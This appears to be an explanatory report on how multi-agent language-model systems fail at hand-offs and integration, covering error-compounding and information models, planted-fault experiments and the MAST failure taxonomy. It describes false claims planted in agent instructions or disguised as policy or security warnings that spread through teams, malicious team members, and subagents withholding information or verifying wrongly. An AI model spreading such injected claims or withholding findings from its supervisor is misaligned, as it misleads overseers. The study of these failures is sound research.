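# Hand-off and integration failures when a language model delegates work to subagents

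## How an orchestrator divides work, and where the division can fail

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result, and repeats until it stops. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in terms of its starting instructions, the record of its conversation so far, and its ability to act through tools. A model's context is the text it can see when it produces its next output, and this has a maximum size. Apart from what the model retains from training, an agent has only its context to work from, so it can't use a fact that appears only in another agent's context.

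Many AI systems now put several agents on one job. One of them, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns each part to a subagent and combines the results. Each subagent usually starts with an empty context of its own. The subagents may all be copies of the same model, differing only in what each has seen. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have this arrangement built in.

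Every such system depends on hand-offs, meaning any transfer of work from one agent to another. Most of the problems described below begin in hand-offs.

### One delegation cycle

Suppose a user asks for a change to a large program. The orchestrator reads the request, the earlier conversation, and any files it has already opened, then decides whether to delegate. In Claude Code, the model decides based on the request and a short description of each kind of subagent. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* page, which dates from when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, Codex delegates only when the user asks it to.

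The orchestrator then divides the work into parts. It often has to set the boundaries before any agent has looked closely at the work on either side of them.

The orchestrator then writes a brief for each subagent, with the instructions and background for its part of the work. In its guide for developers building their own agents on Claude, Anthropic calls the brief the only channel from orchestrator to subagent. The subagent also has its own standing instructions, its tools and, if the developer loads it, the project's file of general rules. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation or the results of its tool calls, so the brief has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision that matters. Nous Research, which develops an agent called Hermes, gives its users an example of a bad brief, "Fix the error", and a good one that names the file and line and explains which function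 returns nothing where the next function expects data.

The subagents then work, often at the same time. By default, Claude Code allows 20 to run at once, and subagents can start their own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation. Each one reads files, runs commands and makes many small decisions, nearly all of which stay in its own context. When it stops, it sends back a report, which is normally all the orchestrator sees of the work. A subagent that has gone through dozens of files may return a few paragraphs. A finding from the third layer passes through three such reports before it reaches the main conversation.

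The last step is integration, which means merging the subagents' outputs and checking whether the merged result does what the user wanted. A system can merge without checking. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) built one for comparison, in which the final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them. The orchestrator also needs to know whether a subagent has finished before it uses the results. Before version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, Claude sometimes reported results for a background subagent that was still running, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

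If the check turns up a problem, the orchestrator can repeat the cycle of brief and report. Claude Code now lets it send a correction to a subagent in the middle of a task, or resume a finished one with its history intact. Both options depend on the orchestrator detecting the problem first.

### Why developers split the work

An orchestrator divides work mainly because context is limited. A big job produces more logs, search results and file contents than one context can hold. OpenAI warns that even when everything fits, useful information gets buried and models perform worse as less relevant text accumulates, an effect developers call context rot. When a context fills up, the agent usually summarises its history and continues from the summary. Anthropic points out in *A harness for every task* that every such summary loses information, including unusual cases and instructions about what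 *not* to do. This loss matters when comparing one agent with many, because a single agent on a long job is in effect handing the work off to its later self.

Subagents can also save time by working in parallel. In a code review, one can check style while others check security and test coverage. Developers can give each subagent different tools, so that one reviewing documentation can read files but not change them. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents as independent reviewers because a subagent that never saw the discussion behind a piece of code does not inherit the blind spots of that discussion.

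The isolation that produces these benefits also causes problems. A single agent keeps everything in one running record, but several agents have to compress what they know into messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss and overhead a "coordination tax". To limit these problems, Anthropic suggests staying with one agent when each step needs the full output of the step before, or when two agents would edit the same file. OpenAI suggests starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, and being more careful with agents that write code in parallel.

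One response is to give the subagent the whole conversation so far. Claude Code can do this with what Anthropic calls a fork, and in recent versions Claude can start one unprompted by default. A thin brief is much less of a problem for a fork. But a fork starts with its context already partly full, inherits the parent's assumptions, and returns only its final result, so information is still lost when it reports back. Two forks that start from the same conversation can also make incompatible choices.

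### Stars, pipelines and peers

In what Kim and colleagues call a centralised arrangement, the orchestrator exchanges messages with each subagent, but the subagents exchange none with each other. If two subagents need to agree on something, they have to do it through the orchestrator. If the orchestrator does not identify that need, they probably won't agree.

In a fixed pipeline, a designer sets the sequence of steps beforehand. Willison's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 commentary on an Anthropic guide, gives the example of one model call that writes a document and a second that translates it. Because the division is already set, a model cannot get it wrong during the run, but the pipeline cannot adapt to a task that its designer did not foresee. Claude Code also offers dynamic workflows, which fall between a fixed pipeline and delegation during the run. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents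 at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that Claude writes a script for the task, and the script then determines what runs next and stores the intermediate results. The model still divides the work, but it does so in advance and in code that a person can read.

Peers talk to each other directly. In Anthropic's agent teams, the agents claim work from a shared task list and message each other, while a lead agent supervises. Kim and colleagues tested a purer form with no orchestrator, in which every agent is linked to every other. Two peers can settle a question themselves, whereas subagents in a star would have to go through the orchestrator. But linking ten agents to one another takes 45 connections, while a star with ten subagents needs only ten. Agents that talk directly can still interfere with each other's files. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* advises users of agent teams to give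 each teammate its own set of files, because teammates do not work in separate copies of the project.

Real products blur these distinctions. In current versions of Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool can write to other named agents, so even a star can include direct links between subagents. Terminology also varies. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" more narrowly, to mean that control of the conversation moves to a specialist agent, which then answers the user itself. OpenAI calls the star "agents as tools", where a manager uses specialists and remains responsible for the answer.

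### Four failures on one booking site

In an invented example, a small hotel asks an AI system for a booking site. The orchestrator starts three subagents. One builds the reservation service, which tracks rooms and dates. Another builds the pages guests see, and the third handles payment. Each part passes its own tests.

Early in the conversation, the owner mentioned that the hotel closes for the first two weeks of January. The orchestrator leaves this out of the brief for the reservation service, and the finished site accepts bookings for those weeks. This is lost context, where one agent has information that another needs but does not pass it on. It can also happen when a subagent reports back. If the reservation subagent discovers that some existing bookings are in a separate spreadsheet but leaves this out of its report, the orchestrator has no way of knowing that those bookings are missing.

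Suppose a guest books a stay from 4 to 7 May. The reservation service treats 7 May as the departure date and blocks three nights, while the payment code treats it as the last night of the stay and charges for four. Either convention would have worked if both parts had used it, but no brief specified which to use. An interface is whatever two parts of the work must agree on to fit together, such as field names, formats, units or, here, the meaning of a date. Interfaces are inconsistent when the parts follow different conventions. Tests of each part alone will tend to miss this, since each part is consistent with itself.

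The guest also gets two confirmation emails, because the reservation and payment subagents each wrote one. The guest has no way to cancel, because the subagent building the pages assumed that cancellation belonged to the reservation service, and the subagent building the service assumed it belonged to the pages. Duplicated and dropped subtasks both come from dividing the work into parts that overlap in one place and leave a gap in another. Dropped subtasks are harder to spot because they don't appear in any subagent's report.

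The last failure is error propagation, in which other agents accept one agent's mistake and build on it. The reservation subagent misreads an old floor plan and reports that the hotel has 14 rooms, when it has 12. The orchestrator copies the figure into a follow-up brief, the subagent building the pages lays out 14 rooms, and the orchestrator repeats the number in its closing summary to the owner. The number now appears in the service, on the pages and in the summary, so it looks better supported than it is.

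These four categories can overlap. If the owner had explained how the hotel counts nights, the wrong charge would be a case of lost context as well as an inconsistent interface.

It is more important to distinguish all four from a subagent simply doing its part badly. If the subagent building the pages has a complete brief and still produces a calendar that crashes in leap years, delegation did not cause the bug. A rough test is to imagine one agent doing the same part with everything relevant in its context. If the mistake would still occur, the division of work did not cause it. By this test, the misread floor plan is an ordinary error, and the delegation failure is that two more agents used the misreading in their work without anyone checking it.

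The test is harder to apply when the orchestrator is at fault. Leaving the January closure out of a brief is a delegation failure, but it is also a model's mistake, and a better model might not have made it. Classifying a failure as a delegation failure therefore does not settle whether stronger models will fix it. Cemri and colleagues, who built a taxonomy of failures from the logs of multi-agent systems, conjecture that better models will not be enough. They compare these systems to human organisations, where capable people can fail badly together because the organisation's structure is flawed. The analogy is reasonable, but the failure rates they report come from systems running GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are several generations old, so the conjecture would have to be tested on current models.

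### Why it matters for assessing AI risk

People who assess the risks of AI want to know how large a project a system could complete on its own. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, expresses this as a time horizon. It estimates how long each test task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each task length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR observed that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps.

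If a model's weak point is sustaining long projects, delegation is an obvious way around it. An orchestrator could cut a month of work into pieces of an hour or two and give each piece to a fresh instance that handles such pieces well. The system might then finish a project that no single instance could. A safety case based on the claim that the model cannot sustain a project of that length would then understate the risk, because it would assess one instance rather than hundreds working together.

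How much this worry matters depends on how reliably the subagents' work can be recombined. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's own default scaffolds, which are the programs that run a model in a loop. Neither Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 seemed to give a longer time horizon. This early result is only weak evidence that delegation adds little, because the test compared whole products without isolating the effect of subagents, one of METR's scaffolds already uses subagents to suggest and rate each next action, and both models are now out of date.

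How easily work can be divided also depends on the kind of project. Almost any system can share out a thousand unrelated calculations, because each one is short and independent of the others. Tracking down a fault in a large system is harder to divide, because each discovery changes where to look next, and an agent that has not followed the search so far is at a disadvantage. An orchestrator that splits such a task still needs competence across the whole of it to decide where to divide it, what to tell each subagent, and whether the combined result is right.

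## Mathematical models of lost information and spreading errors

A few simple calculations help determine whether many short pieces of work will add up to a reliable project. They cover how errors in the parts accumulate, how much information a brief can carry, how many agreements the parts need, and when one agent's mistake spreads to the rest. Each calculation leaves out most of what happens in a real system, so its assumptions deserve as much attention as its results.

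### Compounding errors and checkers

Suppose a project succeeds only if all ten of its subtasks are right, and each subtask independently goes wrong with probability 0.05. The project then succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. With fifty subtasks, the probability drops to about 0.08.

If a checker catches and repairs 80% of errors and never spoils correct work, the error rate per subtask falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The ten-part project then succeeds with probability 0.99^10, about 0.90, compared with 0.95^10, about 0.60, without the checker.

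The gain depends on the checker having a fair chance of noticing each error. Suppose instead that every error starts in a brief, and one brief in twenty contains a mistake. The worker follows the brief, and the checker compares the finished work with the same brief. The checker then approves the mistaken work because it matches, and the project's chance of success stays at 0.60. On the booking site, a checker working from the reservation brief would approve code that accepts guests in early January, because the closure was missing from the brief.

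Most real cases will fall in between. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, multiply the checker's catch rate by the probability that the checker does not share the cause of the worker's error. If half of all errors have a shared cause, the 80% checker catches only 40% of them, and the ten-part project succeeds about 74% of the time. Similarly, running a subtask many times and taking the majority answer removes independent errors, but not mistakes that most copies make together. Anchan and Sen calculate that for a step that fails 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between copies, even unlimited votes leave a failure rate of about 0.7% under their simplest assumption about shared failures, and possibly as high as 3.1% under other assumptions.

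When workers' errors share a cause, the project can succeed more often than when they err independently at the same rate. If a common brief has a 0.05 probability of being wrong and misleading all ten workers, and nobody errs otherwise, the project succeeds 95% of the time, compared with about 60% for independent errors, because all ten failures fall in the same run. The checker doesn't help in this case either.

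*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) expresses compounding as an error amplification factor, which is the probability that the combined output fails divided by the probability p that a single worker errs. With n workers and no checking, the factor is at most n. If a hub checks all the outputs and detects a fraction d of the errors, the factor is at most n(1 − d). Both bounds hold because the probability of at least one undetected error cannot exceed the sum of the workers' individual probabilities, which is np without checking and np(1 − d) with the hub. Dividing by p gives the bounds. For the ten subtasks above, the actual factors are 8.0 without a checker and 1.9 with one, compared with bounds of 10 and 2.

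Banu lists independent worker errors among the assumptions, but the upper bounds hold without this one. The sum rule applies whether or not the events influence each other, and when workers err together the factor only falls, reaching 1 if they always do. The weak point is that Banu treats d as roughly constant across subtasks. An orchestrator that wrote a mistake into the briefs will probably miss it at integration, which puts d near zero for errors that all the workers share. In a separate theorem, Banu allows for correlation between a worker and its checker, and cites Knight and Leveson's finding that separately developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Copies of one language model presumably have even more in common than those versions did.

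The bound also has no term for interface failures. The hotel's payment code and reservation service each met its brief, so neither worker made an error, but the guest still paid for a fourth night. Banu points out that the ordering agrees with the amplification factors Kim and colleagues reported, 17.2 without a central coordinator and 4.4 with one, though those factors measure a different ratio.

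### What a brief can carry

Suppose the hotel owner wants one of four equally likely cancellation rules and has told the orchestrator which one. Picking out one of four takes two yes-or-no answers, so the orchestrator's context holds two bits of information about the rule. In its brief, the orchestrator tells the subagent only that guests can cancel free of charge, which fits two of the four rules, so the subagent has one bit. Reasoning for longer or consulting ten copies of itself won't help the subagent, because nothing in its context distinguishes the two remaining rules. Its best guess will be right half the time.

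The data processing inequality sets a general limit on how much information a brief can carry about the requirements. Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. Let Y be the requirements, C the orchestrator's context and M the brief. If the orchestrator writes M from C alone, then I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C), and whatever a subagent works out from M alone carries no more information about Y than M does. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to messages between agents. The core of its proof is that a reader with C could always write the brief itself and then do whatever the subagent would have done with it, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M.

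This limit applies only while the brief is the subagent's sole source. If the subagent opens a file of hotel policies that the owner wrote, it gets information that never passed through the brief. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools and divided contexts among the ways around the limit. A shared file helps only with the information it contains. The subagent can check a field's name in the source code, but it can't find the January closure in any file if the owner mentioned it only once, in conversation.

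The same limit applies to the reports subagents send back. An orchestrator that asks for verdicts instead of findings risks losing everything that matters, even when the verdicts are accurate. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent's honest estimate that the order is correct is 50%, whatever it has seen. Combining the estimates therefore reveals nothing, although sharing the two connector types would settle the question. In a larger version with 60 test cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the underlying specifications gave 60. Chu and Shen also calculated how much information probability reports would lose in nine versions of a related sensor task. The measured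 penalty for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, was within 0.020 nats of the calculated value in all nine (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

An orchestrator also has to choose what to send before the subagent's work reveals which information it needs. If one agent has a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another has the index of the entry that matters, sending the whole table in advance takes about 1,024 bits, whereas asking first takes ten bits for the question and one for the answer. Chu and Shen tested this with tables of 16 and 64 entries and a limit of 64 tokens. Asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, and sending entries unasked gave it in 74. The advantage disappeared when they compressed the tables enough to fit whole, so asking is most useful when the orchestrator has far more information than a brief can hold.

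### Why a less informed agent can do better

The data processing inequality compares what ideal readers could learn, but language models often use long contexts badly. Tran and Kiela allow for this by distinguishing the full context C from the part of it that the model effectively uses. The inequality guarantees that C holds at least as much information as the brief, but the part the model uses may hold less. A model can therefore do better work from a short brief than from a long conversation that contains everything in the brief and more. Models can also make mistakes when the message is complete. When Chu and Shen gave a model all 1,024 entries of a table in compressed form, it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it needed a larger reasoning allowance to get all 25.

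Anchan and Sen put the two effects into one model. A job is a chain of steps that must all succeed, and steps fail independently. The model defines the risk of a step as the negative logarithm of its success probability, so risks add up along the chain. Each step adds k tokens to the context, and each token in the context raises the risk of a step by λ. A hand-off resets the context but adds a risk of h and leaves the next agent with a note of s tokens. Under these assumptions, handing off after every step is more likely to succeed than using a single agent once the number of steps exceeds 2(h + λs)/(λk). The single agent's added risk grows roughly with the square of the job's length, while the risk from hand-offs grows in proportion to the length. With the paper's illustrative values, the crossover comes at 22 steps. If long contexts do no harm (λ = 0), a single agent never does worse.

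Anchan and Sen tested the mathematical model on a ledger in which some transactions refer back to earlier ones. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model, with its reasoning set to low. Working alone, it got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong when its context was above 36,000. They compared this with a relay in which a fresh agent took over every five transactions, starting from a short note. They predicted the success rates of both the single agent and the relay from separate measurements of context length and hand-off loss. A run succeeded if every scored step was right and each note carried the balance forward correctly.

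| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Relay, predicted | Relay, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The predictions are good, but the hand-off in this test was close to ideal. References reached back at most twelve transactions, and the hand-off note listed the last twelve. An orchestrator on a real project rarely knows this precisely what the next agent will need. The estimate of hand-off loss was also too imprecise to rule out zero, so most of the predictions' accuracy comes from the measured effect of context length. A model that handles long contexts better would have a later crossover, or none on jobs of ordinary length.

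### What the hub has to know

A star layout needs only one link per subagent, but it does not reduce the number of things the parts must agree on. With n parts, there can be up to n(n − 1)/2 interfaces, one for each pair. That is 45 for ten parts and 190 for twenty. Most projects have far fewer, because many parts never interact. But if every pair did share an interface, and each interface had an independent 99% chance of matching, all 45 would match only 64% of the time, and all 190 only 15% of the time.

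An orchestrator can settle all 45 by writing the shared conventions into each of the ten briefs. To do that, it has to know which parts meet and which choices there could go either way. On the booking site, it would have had to foresee that two parts could read the end date of a stay differently.

Banu describes the subagent's side of this problem. If two situations look identical to a worker but call for different actions because of what another worker has done, the worker has to act the same way in both and will be wrong in at least one. The payment subagent receives the same brief whichever convention the reservation service follows. A more capable subagent would be no better at choosing between the conventions, but it might notice the ambiguity and ask.

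The hub has the widest view at integration because it receives every worker's output, and Banu treats cross-checking as a by-product that requires no extra work. But the hub can compare only what it receives. If the payment subagent reports only that payments work and all tests pass, the hub can't check that subagent's date convention against the other workers' conventions.

### When an error spreads

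Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model error propagation much as epidemiologists model infection. They follow one false claim through a team over several rounds. For agent i, s_i(t) is the probability that it has adopted the claim by round t. The matrix A records who reads whom: the entry a_ij is 1 if agent j's output enters agent i's context, and 0 otherwise. The number β is the probability that an agent which holds the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The number δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, through checking or forgetting. The update rule is

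s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))[1 − ∏_j(1 − βa_ij s_j(t))].

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that pick it up from at least one of their sources. The model assumes that sources act independently and that β and δ are the same for every agent throughout.

While few agents hold the claim, its growth depends on ρ(A), the spectral radius of A. This is the long-run factor by which each pass through the network multiplies a quantity. The number of agents holding the claim changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, so the claim spreads when βρ(A) > δ. For five agents, ρ(A) is 4 if every agent reads every other and 2 in a star where the hub exchanges messages with four workers. In a one-way chain it is 0, because anything that enters the chain eventually leaves at the end.

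Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials per arrangement. They used a random codeword as the tracer and counted an agent as infected if the codeword appeared in its output.

| Arrangement | β | δ | βρ(A) | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 0.98 |

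The fitted curves follow the data closely, but they have two free parameters and only four rounds to match, since the first round supplies the starting point. Agents also have nothing to dispute in a meaningless codeword, so the fit shows how readily they copy text rather than how readily they believe a false claim.

The growth condition can miss errors that spread through a chain. The chain's βρ(A) is zero, well below what the condition requires, yet the codeword reached 92% of agents. The condition detects growth sustained by loops, but an error can ruin a pipeline by passing through it once. Many delegated jobs consist of one brief to the subagent and one report back, so a low βρ(A) does not show that they are safe.

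In a further test, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions. They tested six software frameworks, with teams of three or four agents, and in five of the six every agent adopted the notice. Having a reviewer on the team did not reliably stop it. In two frameworks with a star arrangement, the infection rate was 100% in both when the error started in the hub, but 9.7% and 15.9% when it started in a worker.

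The result changed when the false claim arrived as an ordinary message. When stated plainly, it rarely reached the final output, except in one framework working on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the researchers presented it as company policy or a security warning, it reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. So β depends heavily on how a claim reaches an agent, and a value fitted in one setting is a poor guide to another. A brief has the standing of an instruction, which suggests that an orchestrator's honest mistake would spread more like the false policy or warning than like a plainly stated claim, although the experiments do not test honest mistakes directly.

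*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models questioned less of what they received, which lowers δ. In chains of four agents judging synthetic credit applications, small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with 70 billion or more parameters agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1%. Some of that agreement may come from copies of one model reaching the same verdict independently. But changing the order of the roles shifted the larger models' approval rates by at least 14 percentage points, so earlier opinions did influence later ones. The models tested, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are old, and current ones may behave differently.

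### Planting faults in a team

A 2024 experiment replaced members of a team with clumsy or malicious agents. According to the summary in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), a hierarchical team lost 5.5% of its performance, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. Adding agents to challenge or inspect the others' work recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

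In a much larger experiment on newer models, hierarchy had one of the worst results. For *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted, delayed, truncated or altered messages between agents, without changing the agents themselves, across more than 29,000 runs on web, software and office tasks. In the runs with damaged messages, teams with a supervisor succeeded 3.2% of the time, teams in a fixed sequence 3.3%, and teams with a third design, which the paper calls flat, 53.0%.

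The flat design gets its advantage from an extra link added to the same sequence of agents. This link carries the worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision, and the injected faults did not affect it. Nearly all of the advantage came from faults at the point where the worker handed over its evidence. At earlier points, the designs differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The two experiments need not conflict, since a supervisor may well catch a bad answer but be unable to make up for evidence that never arrives.

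This fits the earlier point about shared files, that an agent can recover information missing from a message only if it has another way to reach the source. In one set of web administration runs, Zhou and colleagues deleted a tool result while the worker was still browsing. In 82 of 110 runs, the team later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed.

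Truncated messages were the hardest to notice. Among failures with complete detection records, 76.2% of those caused by truncation gave no immediate sign of trouble, while all of those caused by a missing evidence message did. A missing message tends to stall the work, but a truncated one still reads as a normal report. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support that answer. The success rates therefore partly reflect a strict requirement for evidence.

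Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the design with changing the model. Switching to the flat design rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching among DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. None of the three is a frontier model, and the experiment built a fault into every damaged run, so the comparison does not show how often such faults occur in practice. The result fits the data processing argument, since a better model cannot recover evidence that never reached it.

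## Taxonomies built from the logs of failed runs

Calculations and planted faults show how a hand-off can fail, but not how often each failure occurs in ordinary runs. To measure that, researchers read traces, the full logs of messages, tool calls and outputs from individual runs. They name and define each recurring problem, called a failure mode, and count how often it appears. The counts depend on which systems the researchers ran and how they divided problems into modes.

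### Automatic post-mortems in 2024

*Magentic-One* (2024) includes an early analysis of this kind. In the system it describes, an orchestrator directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o. Reading the long logs by hand was too slow, so the developers had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each run, give it a few short labels, and merge similar labels until the list stopped changing. They built the list from 200 logs and applied it to the rest.

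The most common label was for agents that kept repeating a failed action, such as a web search with the same words. The second most common was for accepting results without checking them. Hand-off failures come under "ineffective team communication", which is fifth in the code book's order of frequency. Its examples include two agents looking up the same order history because nobody had divided the task clearly, and an orchestrator deciding on incomplete information because two subagents did not pass on their findings. Because the label covers both duplicated work and lost context, its frequency can't show how common either one is.

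The labels are also questionable. GPT-4o wrote the post-mortems and the labels for a system that ran on GPT-4o, and one of the ten error codes is for tasks completed successfully.

An experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence that the orchestrator's work matters. The developers replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose which agent would act next. It wrote no plan, kept no record of progress and gave the other agents no explicit instructions. Performance on GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches and file handling, fell by 31%. Because all three were removed at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the missing instructions and how much from the missing plan.

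### Building MAST

Much of the later work builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six experts began with 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five multi-agent frameworks. Each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They labeled what they saw without a preset list of failures, compared the labels across systems, and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces.

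Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they labelled five traces independently, argued over their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.24 in the first round, 0.92 in the second and 0.84 in the third. In the first round, experts looking at the same log largely disagreed about what had gone wrong. The later figures show that people can apply the definitions consistently when they have just spent about ten hours settling them together. Readers who were not part of those discussions would probably agree less.

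OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of the more than 1,600 traces, because labelling them all by hand would have been too expensive. Given the definitions and some worked examples, o1 reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human experts, compared with 0.58 without the examples. It found 77% of the failures the humans had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were ones the humans had not marked. A different model acting as judge might well produce different counts.

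The overall percentages in the October 2025 version of MAST mainly describe systems without an orchestrator that delegates work. This version covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Only four of the seven have an orchestrator that directs other agents in the sense used here: HyperAgent, AppWorld, Magentic-One and OpenManus. These four supply 285 traces, or 17% of the total. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate software companies in which work passes through set stages. AG2, the largest source with 597 traces, mostly contributes conversations between agents about mathematics problems and exam questions.

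### The fourteen modes

MAST groups its failure modes into system design issues (numbers starting with 1), inter-agent misalignment (2) and task verification (3). The shares below come from the October version. They are shares of all labels rather than of runs, and one run can have several labels. The last column gives the nearest delegation failure, if there is one.

| Mode | Definition | Share | Nearest delegation failure |
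|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobeying the task specification | Breaking a stated requirement or constraint | 11.8% | None |
| 1.2 Disobeying the role specification | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% | None |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Needlessly repeating completed steps | 15.7% | Duplicated subtask, loosely |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Losing recent exchanges and going back to an earlier state | 2.8% | Lost context, loosely |
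| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Failing to recognise when to stop | 12.4% | None |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | Restarting a dialogue for no good reason | 2.2% | Lost context, loosely |
| 2.2 Failure to ask for clarification | Acting on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% | Lost context or inconsistent interface |
| 2.3 Task derailment | Drifting away from the objective | 7.4% | None |
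| 2.4 Information withholding | Not sharing information that could affect another agent's decisions | 0.85% | Lost context |
| 2.5 Ignoring another agent's input | Disregarding what another agent reported or advised | 1.9% | Lost context |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | Doing something other than what the agent's own reasoning called for | 13.2% | None, with exceptions |
| 3.1 Premature termination | Stopping before meeting the objectives or exchanging the necessary information | 6.2% | Dropped subtask, loosely |
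| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Skipping some or all of the checks | 8.2% | Error propagation, loosely |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | Checking, but wrongly | 9.1% | Error propagation, loosely |

The category names don't reliably show which failures come from delegation. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for 32% of labels, but nearly two-thirds of that category consists of reasoning-action mismatch and task derailment, which can also occur when an agent works alone. In one of the paper's examples of derailment, an agent correctly works out that a man spent $4,500 at a market and then answers a different question, how much money he had left.

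### Two versions with different figures

The April 2025 version used a little over 200 traces. In that version, "specification issues" (which later became system design issues) accounted for 41.8% of failures, inter-agent misalignment for 36.9% and task verification for 21.3%. The October shares, in the same order, are 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%, but a diagram of the method in the October paper shows 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%.

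*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the April shares. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents prevalence rates as coming from its own runs, but they match MAST's October figures to the decimal place, so they are almost certainly not a separate measurement.

The figures for some individual failure modes changed a lot between versions. Information withholding fell from 1.66% to 0.85%, and ignored input rose from 0.17% to 1.9%. Lost history fell from 3.33% to 2.8%, and step repetition from 17.14% to 15.7%. This is probably partly because the October version added 400 runs on two open models, one of them the very weak CodeLlama-7B. Those 400 runs contain 96 cases of ignored input, 82 of them from CodeLlama.

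### The phone login

The paper's main example of information withholding comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A supervisor agent holds the user's personal details, and a separate agent handles each app. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which defines the username as the account's phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and the login failed. It then told the supervisor that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones, without mentioning that the username had to be a phone number. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong. After more failed logins, the whole task failed.

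A single agent with both the documentation and the user's details would have had everything it needed, so this is a clear delegation failure. It happened in the subagent's report, after a brief that was already wrong. The label of withholding covers only part of the failure. The two agents also understood "username" differently, which is an inconsistent interface. The supervisor failed to ask for clarification, which is a separate mode in MAST, and the phone agent misapplied documentation it had just opened, which is an ordinary error.

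Other examples show that similar behaviour can receive different labels. In HyperAgent, a planner directs a navigator that searches code. In three of the published examples, the navigator identified a possible fix but did not report it to the planner. Cemri and colleagues classify the first as information withholding and disobeying the role specification, the second as a mismatch between reasoning and action, and the third as step repetition, conversation reset and disobeying the role specification. If one in ten of the reasoning-action mismatches were cases of a subagent failing to report a finding, the share for withholding would more than double.

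### How many of these are hand-off failures?

The share of labels that count as hand-off or integration failures depends almost entirely on which modes are included. Withholding and ignored input are the only two modes whose definitions require one agent to have information that another fails to receive or use. They make up 2% of labels in the April version and 3% in October. Adding lost history raises the total to 5% in April and 6% in October. Adding step repetition, as a form of duplicated work, raises it to 22% and 21%. In the October figures, adding resets and failures to ask brings the total to 30%, and adding premature termination and the two verification modes brings it to 54%.

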